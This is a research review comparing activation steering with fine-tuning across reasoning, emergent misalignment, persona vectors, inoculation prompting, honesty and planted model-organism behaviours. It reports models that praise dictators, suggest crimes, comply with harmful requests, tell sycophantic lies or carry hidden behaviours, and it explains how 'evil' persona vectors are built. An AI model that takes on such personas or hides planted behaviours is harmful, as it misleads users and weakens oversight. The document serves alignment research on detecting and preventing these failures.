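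The researchers argue that reinforcement learning amplifies skills the model already has, because a vector could hardly have created them. They acknowledge that this assumes steering can only amplify existing features. The starting scores make their conclusion plausible for at least part of the gain. The smallest Qwen model solved 0.6% of GSM8K problems before training and 73.8% with vectors, but it probably didn't learn arithmetic during training. Its reward depended on boxing its answer in a specified format, and much of the improvement may come from following that format.

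Even smaller edits can achieve much of this. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) changed a model's weights using fixed random matrices multiplied by a few trained numbers. Training 13 numbers with a correct-or-incorrect reward raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, while supervised training of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. They suggest that this is because the reward carries at most one bit per attempt, so there is less to store than when a model has to imitate whole solutions.

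Those 15 points partly reflect the test set-up, since in another comparison the model scores 88.2% before training and the 13 numbers add only 3.6 points. Averaged over six benchmarks, the 13 numbers recover about two-thirds of the gain from full training. The researchers also note that Qwen models may already have been trained on similar problems.

Such an edit multiplies the model's inputs, as LoRA does, and adds no fixed vector. If many kinds of small edit can raise the score, equal scores are weak evidence that two edits do the same thing.

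### "To" and "Step"

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained the vectors one layer at a time to find out how they work. With sampled answers, the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 14.3%, and full training raised this to 43.8%. The best single vector, in a middle layer, reached 40.1%, while a vector in the last layer alone reached 29.4%.

The last-layer vector is easy to interpret because no later layer processes it, so it can only change the scores of the next token. Its strongest effect was to make the model begin its answer with "To", as in "To solve this problem". The researchers then put "To" at the end of the prompt and left the model unedited. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the gain from the vector.

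Llama's last-layer vector favoured "Step" but was much weaker, raising the average from 11.7% to 14.7%. When the model always chose its most likely token, ending the prompt with "Step" worked better than adding the vector, possibly because the vector keeps changing every later token while the word appears only once.

In Qwen, a vector added one layer earlier acts mostly through the final MLP and hardly changes which tokens attend to which. Adding it after the attention step preserved more than half of its gain, and a vector trained at that point did at least as well. Besides "To", the original vector promoted words such as "calculations" in place of "solution", which may keep the model working for longer. It also promoted line breaks and "#", which begins a comment in Python.

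Vectors in early and middle layers are harder to explain. As they propagate through the network, they don't turn into the vectors that training finds in later layers. The shift caused by Qwen's layer-14 vector has a cosine similarity of 0.53 with the vector trained at layer 15, but only 0.11 with the one trained at layer 20.

By the final layer, though, most of the vectors have similar effects. Their average shifts there have cosine similarities of at least 0.75 with each other, but only about 0.21 with the shift from the last-layer vector. The code-name vectors would need to converge in this way if they all set one concept. The convergence suggests that many of the reasoning vectors share some variable near the output, although averages over many tokens can hide differences on individual tokens. Sinii and colleagues compared the vectors only with each other, so this comparison doesn't show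 whether full training produces a similar shift.

Vectors for reasoning also seem less interchangeable than those for code names. When the researchers trained a second vector at layer 14 or 15 and forced it to be perpendicular to the first, it performed worse, and a third did worse still.

### What transfers between related models

If a vector works by setting a feature the model already has, it should also work in a closely related model with the same feature. Sinii and colleagues moved sets of vectors between models from the same family. Vectors from the base Llama model raised the average score of its instruction-tuned version from 3.3% to 17.0%, while vectors trained on the instruction-tuned version raised it to 21.8%. From this and similar results, they conclude that later training largely preserves the directions.

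The success depended on the chat template, the fixed text placed around each problem. The 17.0% came from using the basic model's template. With the template normally used for the instruction-tuned model, the transferred vectors left the score essentially unchanged at 11.7%, compared with 11.8% without them and 26.1% with the model's own vectors. A feature for mathematical reasoning shouldn't depend this much on the template, so the vectors may have partly learned how to start and format an answer after one particular piece of text.

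Other transfers were mixed. Vectors from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model slightly harmed the instruction-tuned version. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar report a similar problem with a different kind of vector, a direction for cognitive biases. It controlled an instruction-tuned model but did not transfer cleanly to a related model trained to reason at length.

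### Better answers and better reasoning

Whether the vectors and full training change the same variable depends on what "reasoning" means. A model can score higher because it writes out its steps more often, or because it makes fewer mistakes when it does. Suppose an unedited model writes out its steps for half the problems. It solves 50% of those and 10% of the rest, for a total of 30%. One edit makes the model always write out its steps, while another makes the steps more reliable without changing how often it writes them.

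| Edit | Writes out steps | Correct with steps | Overall score | Score if the prompt forces steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| changes the habit | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| improves the steps | 50% | 90% | 50% | 90% |

Both edits raise the benchmark score to 50%, so the score alone can't distinguish them. When the prompt forces every model to show its working, only the second edit still improves accuracy. Accuracy therefore depends on both how often a model shows its working and how often it is right when it does, and an edit can change either one separately.

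Some people would count learning to show working as better reasoning. A user who wants correct answers doesn't need to distinguish it from learning to calculate more reliably, but somebody who uses the vector to predict what full training has done does. A model that has learned to show its working may gain little from a prompt that asks for it, while one that has learned to calculate more reliably will keep its advantage over the original model when both are given that prompt.

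The "To" experiment is close to this test. Ending the prompt with "To" recovers roughly a third of the gain from full training in Qwen. If a better opening has the same effect in both models, it can account for at most part of the benefit. Another part may come from making the model choose its most likely token more often. The unedited Qwen model's average rises from 14.3% to 24.8% when it chooses the most likely token every time.

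On the value check, the vectors and full training agree closely on accuracy, but nobody has shown that they agree on either of the two quantities behind it. Most of the effects check hasn't been done either. All six benchmarks test mathematics, and a model with vectors trained on mathematics could still differ considerably from a fully trained one in its essays or manners.

The path is clearest for the last-layer vector, which is added after all the model's internal computation for the current token. It can therefore affect later steps of a solution only through the tokens it helps choose. Researchers could remove that influence by giving every model the same half-finished solutions and asking for the next step. The last-layer vector should then lose most of its advantage. If the fully trained model kept a large lead, training must have improved something that the choice of "To" does not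 affect.

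## Unwanted character traits: whether training moves a model along the steering direction

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. When asked about things unrelated to code, the resulting model praised dictators and recommended crimes. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment when training on narrow bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. The code itself can't be the whole cause, because most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

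Training on bad advice has the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the trained model suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

One explanation is that the model already represents what kind of character is speaking, and that training on bad examples shifts this representation, which affects the model's behavior on every topic. Researchers can also steer a model towards evil or sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) by adding a vector to its activations. If training and steering shift the same representation, they are two ways of changing the same variable.

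The effect does not appear reliably. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that it depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, without changing the content. The misalignment rate differed by about half on average between the two formats. The measured rate also depends on the questions asked. Betley and colleagues saw misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48.

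### How to compute a persona vector

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in a 2025 paper of that name. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build one for "evil". A model prompted to be evil answers questions that invite the trait, and a second model discards any answers that aren't evil. The same process produces a set of answers without the trait. The researchers then run the model they want to steer on both sets, average its activations over all the answer tokens at each layer, and subtract one average from the other, as with other steering vectors.

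The two sets differ in content as well as character, so the vector may partly reflect what evil answers tend to be about. Nadaf avoids this by running the model on the same answer twice, once after a prompt that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that describes the speaker as careful. Because the answer is identical, any difference in activations comes from how the prompt describes the speaker.

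Nadaf repeated this for medicine, finance, sport and code, keeping four directions for each. On a scale where 1 means the same four directions, the sets from different domains overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random sets. The model had not yet received any bad training, so fine-tuning can't have created this shared structure.

### Movement along the vector

Chen and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved a model's activations along each persona vector, and found that the movement predicted how much of the trait the model showed afterwards. This is the weakest kind of evidence that training and steering act on the same variable, because fine-tuning changes activations in many directions, and some of those changes may accompany a trait without contributing to it. Nadaf notes that the negative traits in this work tended to move together, so a model that has become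 more sycophantic may well have moved along the "evil" vector too.

The relation is also weaker across individual prompts than across whole models. Li and colleagues tested three misaligned models on eight questions, which they changed slightly by paraphrasing them or adding random tokens at the end. These changes often made a model's answers much more or less evil. They then checked whether the activation's position along a misalignment direction predicted the change in the answers. The correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.69 across six combinations of model and type of change. If position along the direction were the value of the trait, it should predict these changes much more consistently.

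Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested for causation by steering with the directions that training had changed. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a large dictionary. Theirs had 2.1 million latents. They compared GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice, picked 1,000 latents whose activity had risen, and steered with each. Ten of these controlled misalignment most strongly.

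The strongest latent, named "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity also separated every misaligned model examined from every aligned one. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the latent was already more active, although the model still scored 0% on misalignment. A variable shared by steering and fine-tuning could behave this way if it had to pass some threshold before the model's answers changed.

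Training also makes some latents less active. OpenAI's later study *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found several of these that could realign the model when turned back up. But lowering many of these latents in the original model did little to misalign it. Fine-tuning therefore changes more than a toxic persona, and a single steering vector may reproduce only part of the change.

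### Removing a direction from a trained model

Removing a direction tests whether a trained model depends on it to produce the behaviour. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Anna Soligo and colleagues took the difference between a misaligned model's average activations on its misaligned and aligned answers, and removed that direction while the model ran. According to Nadaf, this cut misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25% when done at every layer, and to 4% when done at one layer.

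Soligo and colleagues took a direction computed from one model's bad answers and removed it from two models trained on other data and with other LoRA set-ups. Misalignment fell by 90% and 78%. This is a harder test than removing the direction from the original model, because a direction computed from a model's own bad answers is likely to be related to them even if it has little to do with what other training runs change. The directions they extracted from different models were also very similar, with cosine similarities above 0.8 at nearly every layer.

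All these models started from the same released model, however, and their training data had a similar format. Li and colleagues tried more varied data:

| Training sets compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |

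An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the model's own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%.

If the insecure-code direction were irrelevant to the medical model, removing it should have changed little. Perhaps it overlaps with something that was suppressing the misalignment. "Misalignment" doesn't seem to be a single direction along which every bad dataset moves a model. Steering with a vector from one misaligned model is therefore poor evidence about another unless their training data are alike. Even where the directions agree, different components of the network may produce the behaviour (*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, 2026).

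The directions that Nadaf extracted before any bad training account for less of the finished model's behaviour. Removing them as a misaligned model generated text eliminated 36% of its misalignment (95% interval 17% to 52%), but removing random directions eliminated none. The rest may depend on something else, or this way of removing the directions may be too weak.

Steering vectors can also replace training. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) subtracts a base model's activations from a fine-tuned model's and finds that steering with the difference causes misalignment in unrelated tasks. Nadaf added the directions found before training to the original model and got misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, while a random vector of the same size produced none. As with the vectors that replace adapters, training may still cause the behavior through a different mechanism.

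### Preventative steering as a substitution test

Preventative steering combines steering and fine-tuning in one training run. Chen and colleagues add the persona vector to a model's activations while they fine-tune it on bad data, then remove the vector before anyone uses the model. Adding the "evil" vector during training leaves the model less evil than ordinary fine-tuning does. On the most extreme evil dataset that Grant and colleagues used, a Qwen model scored 91.7 out of 100 for evil after ordinary fine-tuning and 33.3 after fine-tuning with the vector.

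A simple calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose the level of evil that best fits the training data is 3. The vector supplies an amount s and the weights learn to supply w. Training reduces the error

(s + w − 3)²

so the weights end up supplying w = 3 − s. Without the vector, they learn the full 3. If the vector supplies 2, they learn only 1, which is all that remains when the vector is gone. If the vector supplies 5, the weights learn −2 to cancel the excess. Had the vector acted on something unrelated, the weights would have learned 3 however strong it was. If supplying the trait by vector leaves the weights with less of it, the two act on something shared.

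The formula also predicts that subtracting the vector during training will make the final model worse, since s = −2 gives w = 5. Lyndon Drake and Zandi Eberstadt tried this in 2026 on a 7-billion-parameter model. Nadaf reports that broad misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, while a random vector of the same size lowered it. Drake and Eberstadt trained only one model for each condition, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

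Grant and colleagues found the turning point that the calculation predicts. As they increased the strength of the evil vector, the model's initial error on the evil data fell until the strength reached 0.75, then rose. At about the same strength, the training signal along the vector changed from raising the activation to lowering it. Their standard strength was 2, so they were adding more of the vector than the data required, and the weights were learning to cancel some of it.

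In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) taught a Qwen model 1,000 facts about events after its original training. It learned 93% of them but also hallucinated more. Steering the finished model until hallucination returned to normal reduced its accuracy on the new facts to 37%. Preventative steering, which is applied during training, reduced hallucination by the same amount and kept accuracy at 79%.

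### Other ways to get the same result

A model could learn to be evil only when the vector is present, treating it as a cue. Removing the vector would then remove the behaviour, even if the vector had nothing to do with evil. Grant and colleagues tested this with a random vector and a sycophancy vector, each the same size as the evil one. The models kept 98% and 95% of the evil they would have learned without any defence. A cue alone is therefore not enough to suppress the behaviour, although context still matters. When the researchers changed the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) between training and testing, most of the evil that had survived the defence also disappeared.

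The vector might also interfere with learning in general. Grant and colleagues checked this by writing all the evil training answers in capital letters. Training with the vector reduced the share of the model's output in capitals from 99.4% to 50.8%, and the evil score from 91.9 to 37.5. The evil vector evidently suppresses a harmless habit too, so substitution for evil can't explain all of its effect on the evil score.

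A third possibility causes the most trouble for the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning. Training with a vector may teach the weights to produce its opposite, as when w was −2 in the example. The finished model then has a built-in vector steering it away from the trait, which would make it less evil even if ordinary training had made it evil through a different mechanism.

There is good evidence that this happens. Chen and Arditi also fine-tuned a model on answers it had written itself, so the data contained no new trait for a steering vector to replace. Adding the vectors for sycophancy and hallucination during this training still reduced both traits from their usual levels to about zero. The reduction must therefore have come from weights that learned to oppose the vectors.

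Grant and colleagues tested ordinary fine-tuning by training a model on evil data without a steering vector. They deleted the part of the training signal that pointed along the evil direction, at every layer and token. After one round of training, the model scored 89.6, compared with 90.0 when they deleted nothing. Similarly, Nadaf found that preventing weight updates along the pre-existing persona directions left misalignment at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction.

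But when Nadaf removed the same directions from the activations throughout training, misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. These results can be consistent because a weight change that writes nothing along a direction in one layer may still raise the activation along that direction several layers later. Removing the direction from the activations prevents that increase, but deleting part of the training signal does not.

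On this reading, fine-tuning has to work through the persona directions, even though it does not have to push along them directly. However, the model with the directions removed also stopped giving the bad advice it had been trained to give, and its score on that task fell from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf can't tell whether the procedure removed a misaligned persona or the model's ability to portray any bad character.

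### Inoculation prompting

A prompt can also supply a trait during training. In inoculation prompting (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, *Inoculation Prompting*, 2025), the training examples include an instruction to show the unwanted trait. The researchers remove the instruction after training, and the model then shows less of the trait than it would have after ordinary training. If this works simply because something outside the weights supplied the trait, the prompt and the vector should have much the same effect on the model.

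To compare the two defences, Grant and colleagues set each to a strength that let the model learn about half of the harmless habit of writing in capitals. They then trained the model on evil data.

| Training | Evil score afterwards | Movement along the evil vector |
|---|---|---|
| no defence | 91.7 | +5.7 |
| inoculation prompting | 31.6 | +2.2 |
| preventative steering | 33.3 | −7.0 |

The two defended models are about equally evil, but they moved in opposite directions along the vector. The model trained with steering is now on the harmless side of where it started, yet it gives far more evil answers than a model trained on ordinary data, which scored 0 in a shorter run. Some of its evil must therefore come from something that average position along this vector doesn't measure. This is the clearest failure of the value check in the case, because the two models have similar trait scores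 but very different values of the supposed variable.

The methods also differ on other measurements. The inoculation prompt reduced the model's initial error on the evil data from 3.70 to 3.36, which fits the idea that the instruction already explains why the answers are evil. The vector raised it to 3.97. Grant and colleagues also continued training models that were already very evil. Preventative steering left them 61 points less evil than continued training without a defence, while inoculation lowered the score by only 0.7. A single fixed prompt worked better than the rotating set of three used here, but still reduced the trait much less than the vector did.

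Part of the inoculated trait may also be hidden rather than absent. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring the suppressed behaviour back more strongly when they put the model in an internal state close to its state during training. Similarity of internal state predicted this better than similarity of wording. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen models. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) also links this dependence on a trigger to backdoors. An inoculated model may therefore match a steered one on ordinary questions but differ from it on questions that resemble the training prompt.

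Claims that either defence completely removes emergent misalignment deserve some suspicion. Many tests use only the eight questions from the original study, on which misalignment was more than three times as common as on the wider set. Sampling hundreds of answers to each question doesn't make the test any broader. If an undefended model gives misaligned answers 2% of the time, perhaps because of one or two of the questions, a fall to zero is very little evidence of how the defended model would answer others.

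Putting the inoculation prompt back to test for hidden traits can give an ambiguous result. A model that stays harmless when told to be evil may have lost the trait, or it may have become worse at following instructions or more inclined to refuse. Researchers would need to measure instruction-following and refusal separately to tell these explanations apart.

### Side effects and the spread of bad behaviour

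Steering and training differ most on the effects check. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested their models on several kinds of misbehaviour and compiled a profile of each model's results. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent made it recommend more illegal acts but did not reduce its accuracy, whereas steering with the sarcasm and satire latent did. Training on each bad dataset produced a different profile, and none of these matched the profile of any single latent. A combination of latents might match better, but then "misaligned persona" would be ambiguous in the way total cholesterol is, because the same level could come from different mixes with different effects.

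The pattern across prompts also differs. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned models were most evil on prompts whose activations were close to those of the training data. Across four models trained on insecure code, the correlation between this distance and evil averaged −0.75. For models that were only instructed to be evil, it averaged −0.08 and varied greatly between models. This compares fine-tuning with prompting rather than steering, but a steering vector that reproduced fine-tuning would have to produce the same dependence on distance even though the vector is the same for every prompt.

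Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tested steering directly. They trained five models to give unsafe advice on one topic and measured how far the behavior spread to other topics. To compare rates of unsafe answers, they converted each rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% became 0 and 84% became 1. On this scale, the rate for home repairs rose almost linearly with the rate for medicine. The slope was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three.

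For example, suppose training raises the rate of unsafe medical answers from 50% to 84%, and the rate of unsafe answers about home repairs starts at 20%. Training the early layers would raise the home-repair rate to about 42%, while training the late layers would raise it to about 32%. Two models that are equally unsafe on the topic they were trained on can therefore differ on other topics because different layers learned the behaviour.

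Mukherjee and colleagues computed steering vectors from a fine-tuned model's activations on unsafe and safe answers, then added them to the original Qwen model one layer at a time. The vectors worked best in the middle layers and had little effect in early or late ones, whereas the slope for fine-tuning had fallen with depth. A researcher who used steering to find the layers where training would spread unsafe behaviour least would probably choose the wrong ones.

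Persona vectors can also affect safety in ways their names don't suggest. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) finds that steering a Llama model towards conscientiousness pushes its activations away from refusal. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) looks for such effects by fine-tuning three models on data that taught hallucination, with and without the hallucination vector, and measuring how often they complied with harmful requests from the HarmBench test.

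| Model | Harmful compliance, no vector | Harmful compliance, strongest vector | Hallucination, strongest vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The vector prevented much more harmful compliance than hallucination, mostly at steering strengths where hallucination was still above 96%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, hardly changed, so a researcher who measured only MMLU and hallucination, the target trait, would have missed the larger effect on harmful compliance.

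Tang and colleagues suggest that training on the hallucination data had weakened refusal and that the vector counteracted this. Llama complied with 61% of the harmful requests after training on the hallucination data but only 8% after training on the sycophancy data. If Tang and colleagues are right, the vector and the training do act on the same variable, but it is closer to a willingness to answer anything than to hallucination. A model that never declines will invent facts and help with harmful requests. The substitution would still have worked, but the vector would be mislabeled, and anyone using it to study hallucination would mostly be studying refusal.

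The results for sycophancy are less consistent. With the vector, harmful compliance on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9% in Llama, fell from 20% to 14% in the smaller Qwen model and did not change overall in the larger one. Results on other safety tests sometimes moved in the opposite direction. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

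Tang and colleagues also steered the original models without fine-tuning, but only away from the traits. Those models started with trait scores between 4% and 34%, while the fine-tuned ones started between 89% and 100%, so the experiments don't compare the two methods at the same trait level. To complete the effects check, someone would have to steer an original model *towards* hallucination until it hallucinates as often as the fine-tuned one on the same questions, and then compare how often the two models comply with harmful requests.

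## Honesty and planted behaviours: one trait installed in different ways

Ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's activations only indirectly, by rewarding certain answers. Fine-tuning can also target the activations directly, by rewarding the model when they point along a chosen steering vector. Ackerman (2024), in *Representation Tuning*, compared this method with steering and ordinary fine-tuning as ways to change honesty in Llama-2-13b-chat. *Representation Engineering* (2023) had earlier pursued honesty both by adding vectors and by training low-rank matrices, and both methods raised scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions.

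Ackerman's vector came from pairs of prompts containing a true-or-false claim. One prompt in each pair included an instruction always to be honest, followed by the correct answer, and the other included an instruction to be dishonest when that served the model, followed by the wrong answer. The vector was, as usual, the average difference in activations between the two.

The study compares four models:

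- the original model
- a steered model, with the vector added as it runs
- an activation-trained model, fine-tuned until its activations pointed more nearly along the vector, with a smaller penalty for wrong answers to keep its text coherent
- a text-trained model, fine-tuned to give the correct answer to the same kind of claim

The last one learned to produce only a single letter, A for true or B for false. Ackerman also made dishonest versions of all three edits.

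On simple facts like those in the training data, the two fine-tuned models did similarly well, and both came close to a perfect score. The original was already good at this, so there was little room for a difference. Open-ended questions separated them. Ackerman used 20 moral dilemmas, such as what to tell a child who asks whether Santa Claus is real, and 21 prompts that tempt the model to lie, such as one in which a travel agent on commission has to answer a question about a dirty resort. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged whether each edited model's reply was more honest than the original's. These are Claude's judgements, with ties left out:

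| Edit | Dilemmas: edited model more honest | Dilemmas: original more honest | Lying prompts: edited model more honest | Lying prompts: original more honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| steering | 60% | 20% | 61.9% | 38.1% |
| activation training | 65% | 15% | 71.4% | 19.1% |
| text training | 30% | 30% | 33.3% | 23.8% |

Neither the text-trained model nor the version trained to give wrong answers differed significantly from the original, whichever judge rated them. Claude rated the wrong-answer version less honest than the original on 30% of the dilemmas and more honest on 35%. It rated the model steered towards dishonesty less honest on 80% and more honest on 5%.

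The steered model behaved much like the activation-trained model, but the two fine-tuned models behaved differently from each other, so the results don't divide neatly between steering and fine-tuning. When Claude compared the two fine-tuned models on all 41 questions, it preferred the activation-trained one 61% of the time and the text-trained one 27%. The samples are small, and the model steered towards honesty didn't differ significantly from the original, so its resemblance to the activation-trained model is only suggestive.

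### Correct answers without the honesty direction

Ackerman also measured the cosine similarity between each model's activations and the honesty vector while the model answered TruthfulQA questions. The original model showed moderate similarity in its middle and later layers. The activation-trained model showed strong similarity at the layers its training targeted. The text-trained model showed lower similarity than the original. Ackerman takes this as a sign that the text-trained model gets its correct answers by a different mechanism.

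The strong similarity in the activation-trained model is expected because its training rewarded that similarity, and steering adds the vector directly. Only the text-trained model's training left open whether it would use this direction, so only that model tests whether ordinary training for correct answers changes the variable that steering changes. Such training apparently doesn't change it. If the direction measures honesty, two models can be about equally accurate on simple facts while having very different values of honesty, and the edits fail the value check.

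A lower cosine similarity in the text-trained model doesn't prove that its honesty component fell, because cosine similarity also depends on parts of the activation that have nothing to do with honesty. Suppose the honesty direction is (0, 1) and training changes an activation from (3, 4) to (8, 6). The honesty component rises from 4 to 6, but the cosine falls from 0.8 to 0.6 because the other component grows more. Measuring the honesty component directly would show whether it fell.

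A broader reply is that the direction was a poor measure of honesty, so the text-trained model may have become more honest in a way the vector doesn't measure. Ackerman warns that separating the behaviour of interest from everything that varies with it takes considerable care. Here, the two sets of prompts differed in the persona the model was told to adopt as well as in the truth of the answer. Accuracy also isn't the same as honesty. A model that has absorbed the myth that red capes anger bulls is being honest when it repeats it. Training that corrects the myth makes the model more accurate without changing its honesty.

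Later research makes the reply more plausible. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that the direction separating true from false statements varies a lot between layers. It appears in earlier layers for factual questions and in later ones for reasoning, and simple instructions to judge correctness also change it. A vector computed from prompts with persona instructions may therefore be a poor measure for prompts without them.

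*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) finds that models have a general truth direction that works across many domains, as well as directions specific to one domain. Steering along the specific directions made models more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while steering along the general direction made performance slightly worse. A direction can evidently detect truth well without helping to produce it. The paper also finds that post-training (the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant) rearranges these directions, moving sycophantic lies further from other kinds of lie. Fine-tuning could likewise have moved the honesty direction in Ackerman's text-trained model, leaving the old vector pointing at something else.

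If the vector doesn't measure honesty, the text-trained model could still have become more honest, but adding the vector to the steered model didn't set honesty directly. Both edits might still affect a common honesty variable later in the computation, but the answers to the open-ended questions count against this. A model that had become more honest internally should have answered at least some of the dilemmas more honestly. Text training made no detectable difference to those answers, so the model probably just learned to choose the right letter.

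Ackerman did not run the path check. If the text-trained model uses a different mechanism, it should keep its accuracy when researchers hold its honesty component at the original level. The activation-trained model should lose most of its advantage under the same treatment, unless the small penalty for wrong answers also trained a second route.

The evidence on side effects is limited. Both kinds of fine-tuned model predicted ordinary text about as well as the original. Ackerman had the impression that small changes to a prompt affected the activation-trained models more, but didn't measure this.

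### Matching outputs and matching activations

Ackerman's two kinds of training differed in content as well as method, since an honesty vector and a list of correct letters contain different information. Consistency training gives a fairer comparison because both of its methods use the model's own behaviour as the target. Suppose a model answers a question correctly but changes its answer when the user suggests a wrong one. Researchers can train it to write what it wrote without the suggestion, or to have the *activations* it had without the suggestion.

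*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) tried both training on outputs and training on activations. According to *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), the two methods reduced sycophancy by similar amounts, but training on outputs protected better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Training on activations had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests. Someone who tested only sycophancy could easily have treated the two methods as interchangeable.

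Methods that match internal states do seem to resemble one another. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) compared three of them on a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. At a middle layer, the three methods shifted outputs in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.75 for the attention output and about 0.79 for the MLP output.

### The same behaviour from seven kinds of training

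If two kinds of fine-tuning can differ this much, it matters how much fine-tuning methods vary in general. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, provide the best evidence on this. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known odd behaviour, so that they can test whether their tools would find it. Szablewski and colleagues planted three such behaviours in two small models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters:

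- asserting false facts about baking cakes, such as an oven temperature of 450°F
- favouring Italian food when a conversation turns to food
- mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military

The researchers used three main kinds of training. Preference training raises the probability of a reply that shows the behaviour relative to one that doesn't. Transcript training teaches the model to imitate replies that show the behaviour. Document training uses texts such as news articles, advertisements and CVs that convey the behaviour indirectly. The researchers applied each kind to a finished model, either with the behaviour's data alone or with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in, which makes six methods. For the seventh, they started from an earlier stage of OLMo and repeated its original preference training with less than 2.5% of the data altered or added. In this integrated version,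 the model learns the odd behaviour while it learns to be a normal assistant. Gemma went through an equivalent extra stage.

All seven methods update every weight, so the results don't reflect the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning. The researchers also adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until each behaviour appeared about equally often under every method. The OLMo models they kept for the main comparison mentioned submarines in 75% to 81% of replies to military prompts, compared with 21% before training. On unrelated prompts, none of the trained models in the main comparison showed its planted behaviour more than 1% of the time. Judged by these rates alone, the seven methods had about the same effect.

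### Steering with the change that training made

To see what each method had changed inside the model, Szablewski and colleagues computed a steering vector for each trained model. They ran the model and its ancestor, the version from before the normal or altered preference training, on 10,000 ordinary conversations and averaged the difference in their activations near the start of the reply. They then added this vector to the trained model's activations while it answered 20 prompts unrelated to the behaviour, such as a request for a bedtime story about a shy robot. For each model they used the largest steering strength that left the text coherent.

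A language model then read steered and unsteered replies and guessed what the training had instilled. A second model, given the right answer, scored the guess from 1 to 5. A high score means that amplifying the average change in activations makes the behaviour appear in conversations where it doesn't belong. Guesses based on unsteered replies alone scored close to 1 for most models. Two OLMo models trained on submarine documents showed signs of their training without any steering, so the researchers left them out of the main results.

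Scores varied widely among models that showed the same behaviour equally often. The integrated version had the lowest or nearly the lowest score for every behaviour in both OLMo and Gemma. Otherwise, a method's rank for one behaviour mostly didn't predict its rank for another. The best layer to steer also depended on the behaviour. In OLMo, the vectors for Italian food worked better in the middle layer, while those for submarines worked better in the last two.

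A second measurement gives a clearer idea of the size of these differences. The researchers converted the average activation differences into token probabilities and added up the probability of tokens related to the behaviour. These are the results for submarines in the last two of OLMo's 16 layers:

| Training | Replies mentioning submarines | Related tokens, second-to-last layer | Related tokens, last layer |
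|---|---|---|---|
| integrated | 80.5% | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| preference, mixed | 77.5% | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| preference, unmixed | 74.9% | 10.1% | 20.8% |
| transcripts, mixed | 76.6% | 0.8% | 16.2% |
| transcripts, unmixed | 75.2% | 0.3% | 68.7% |

Training on unmixed transcripts gives the lowest figure in one layer and by far the highest in the next. Every model in the table talks about submarines at nearly the same rate, but a researcher testing whether fine-tuning moves a model along a submarine direction could get almost any answer, depending on the method and layer they chose.

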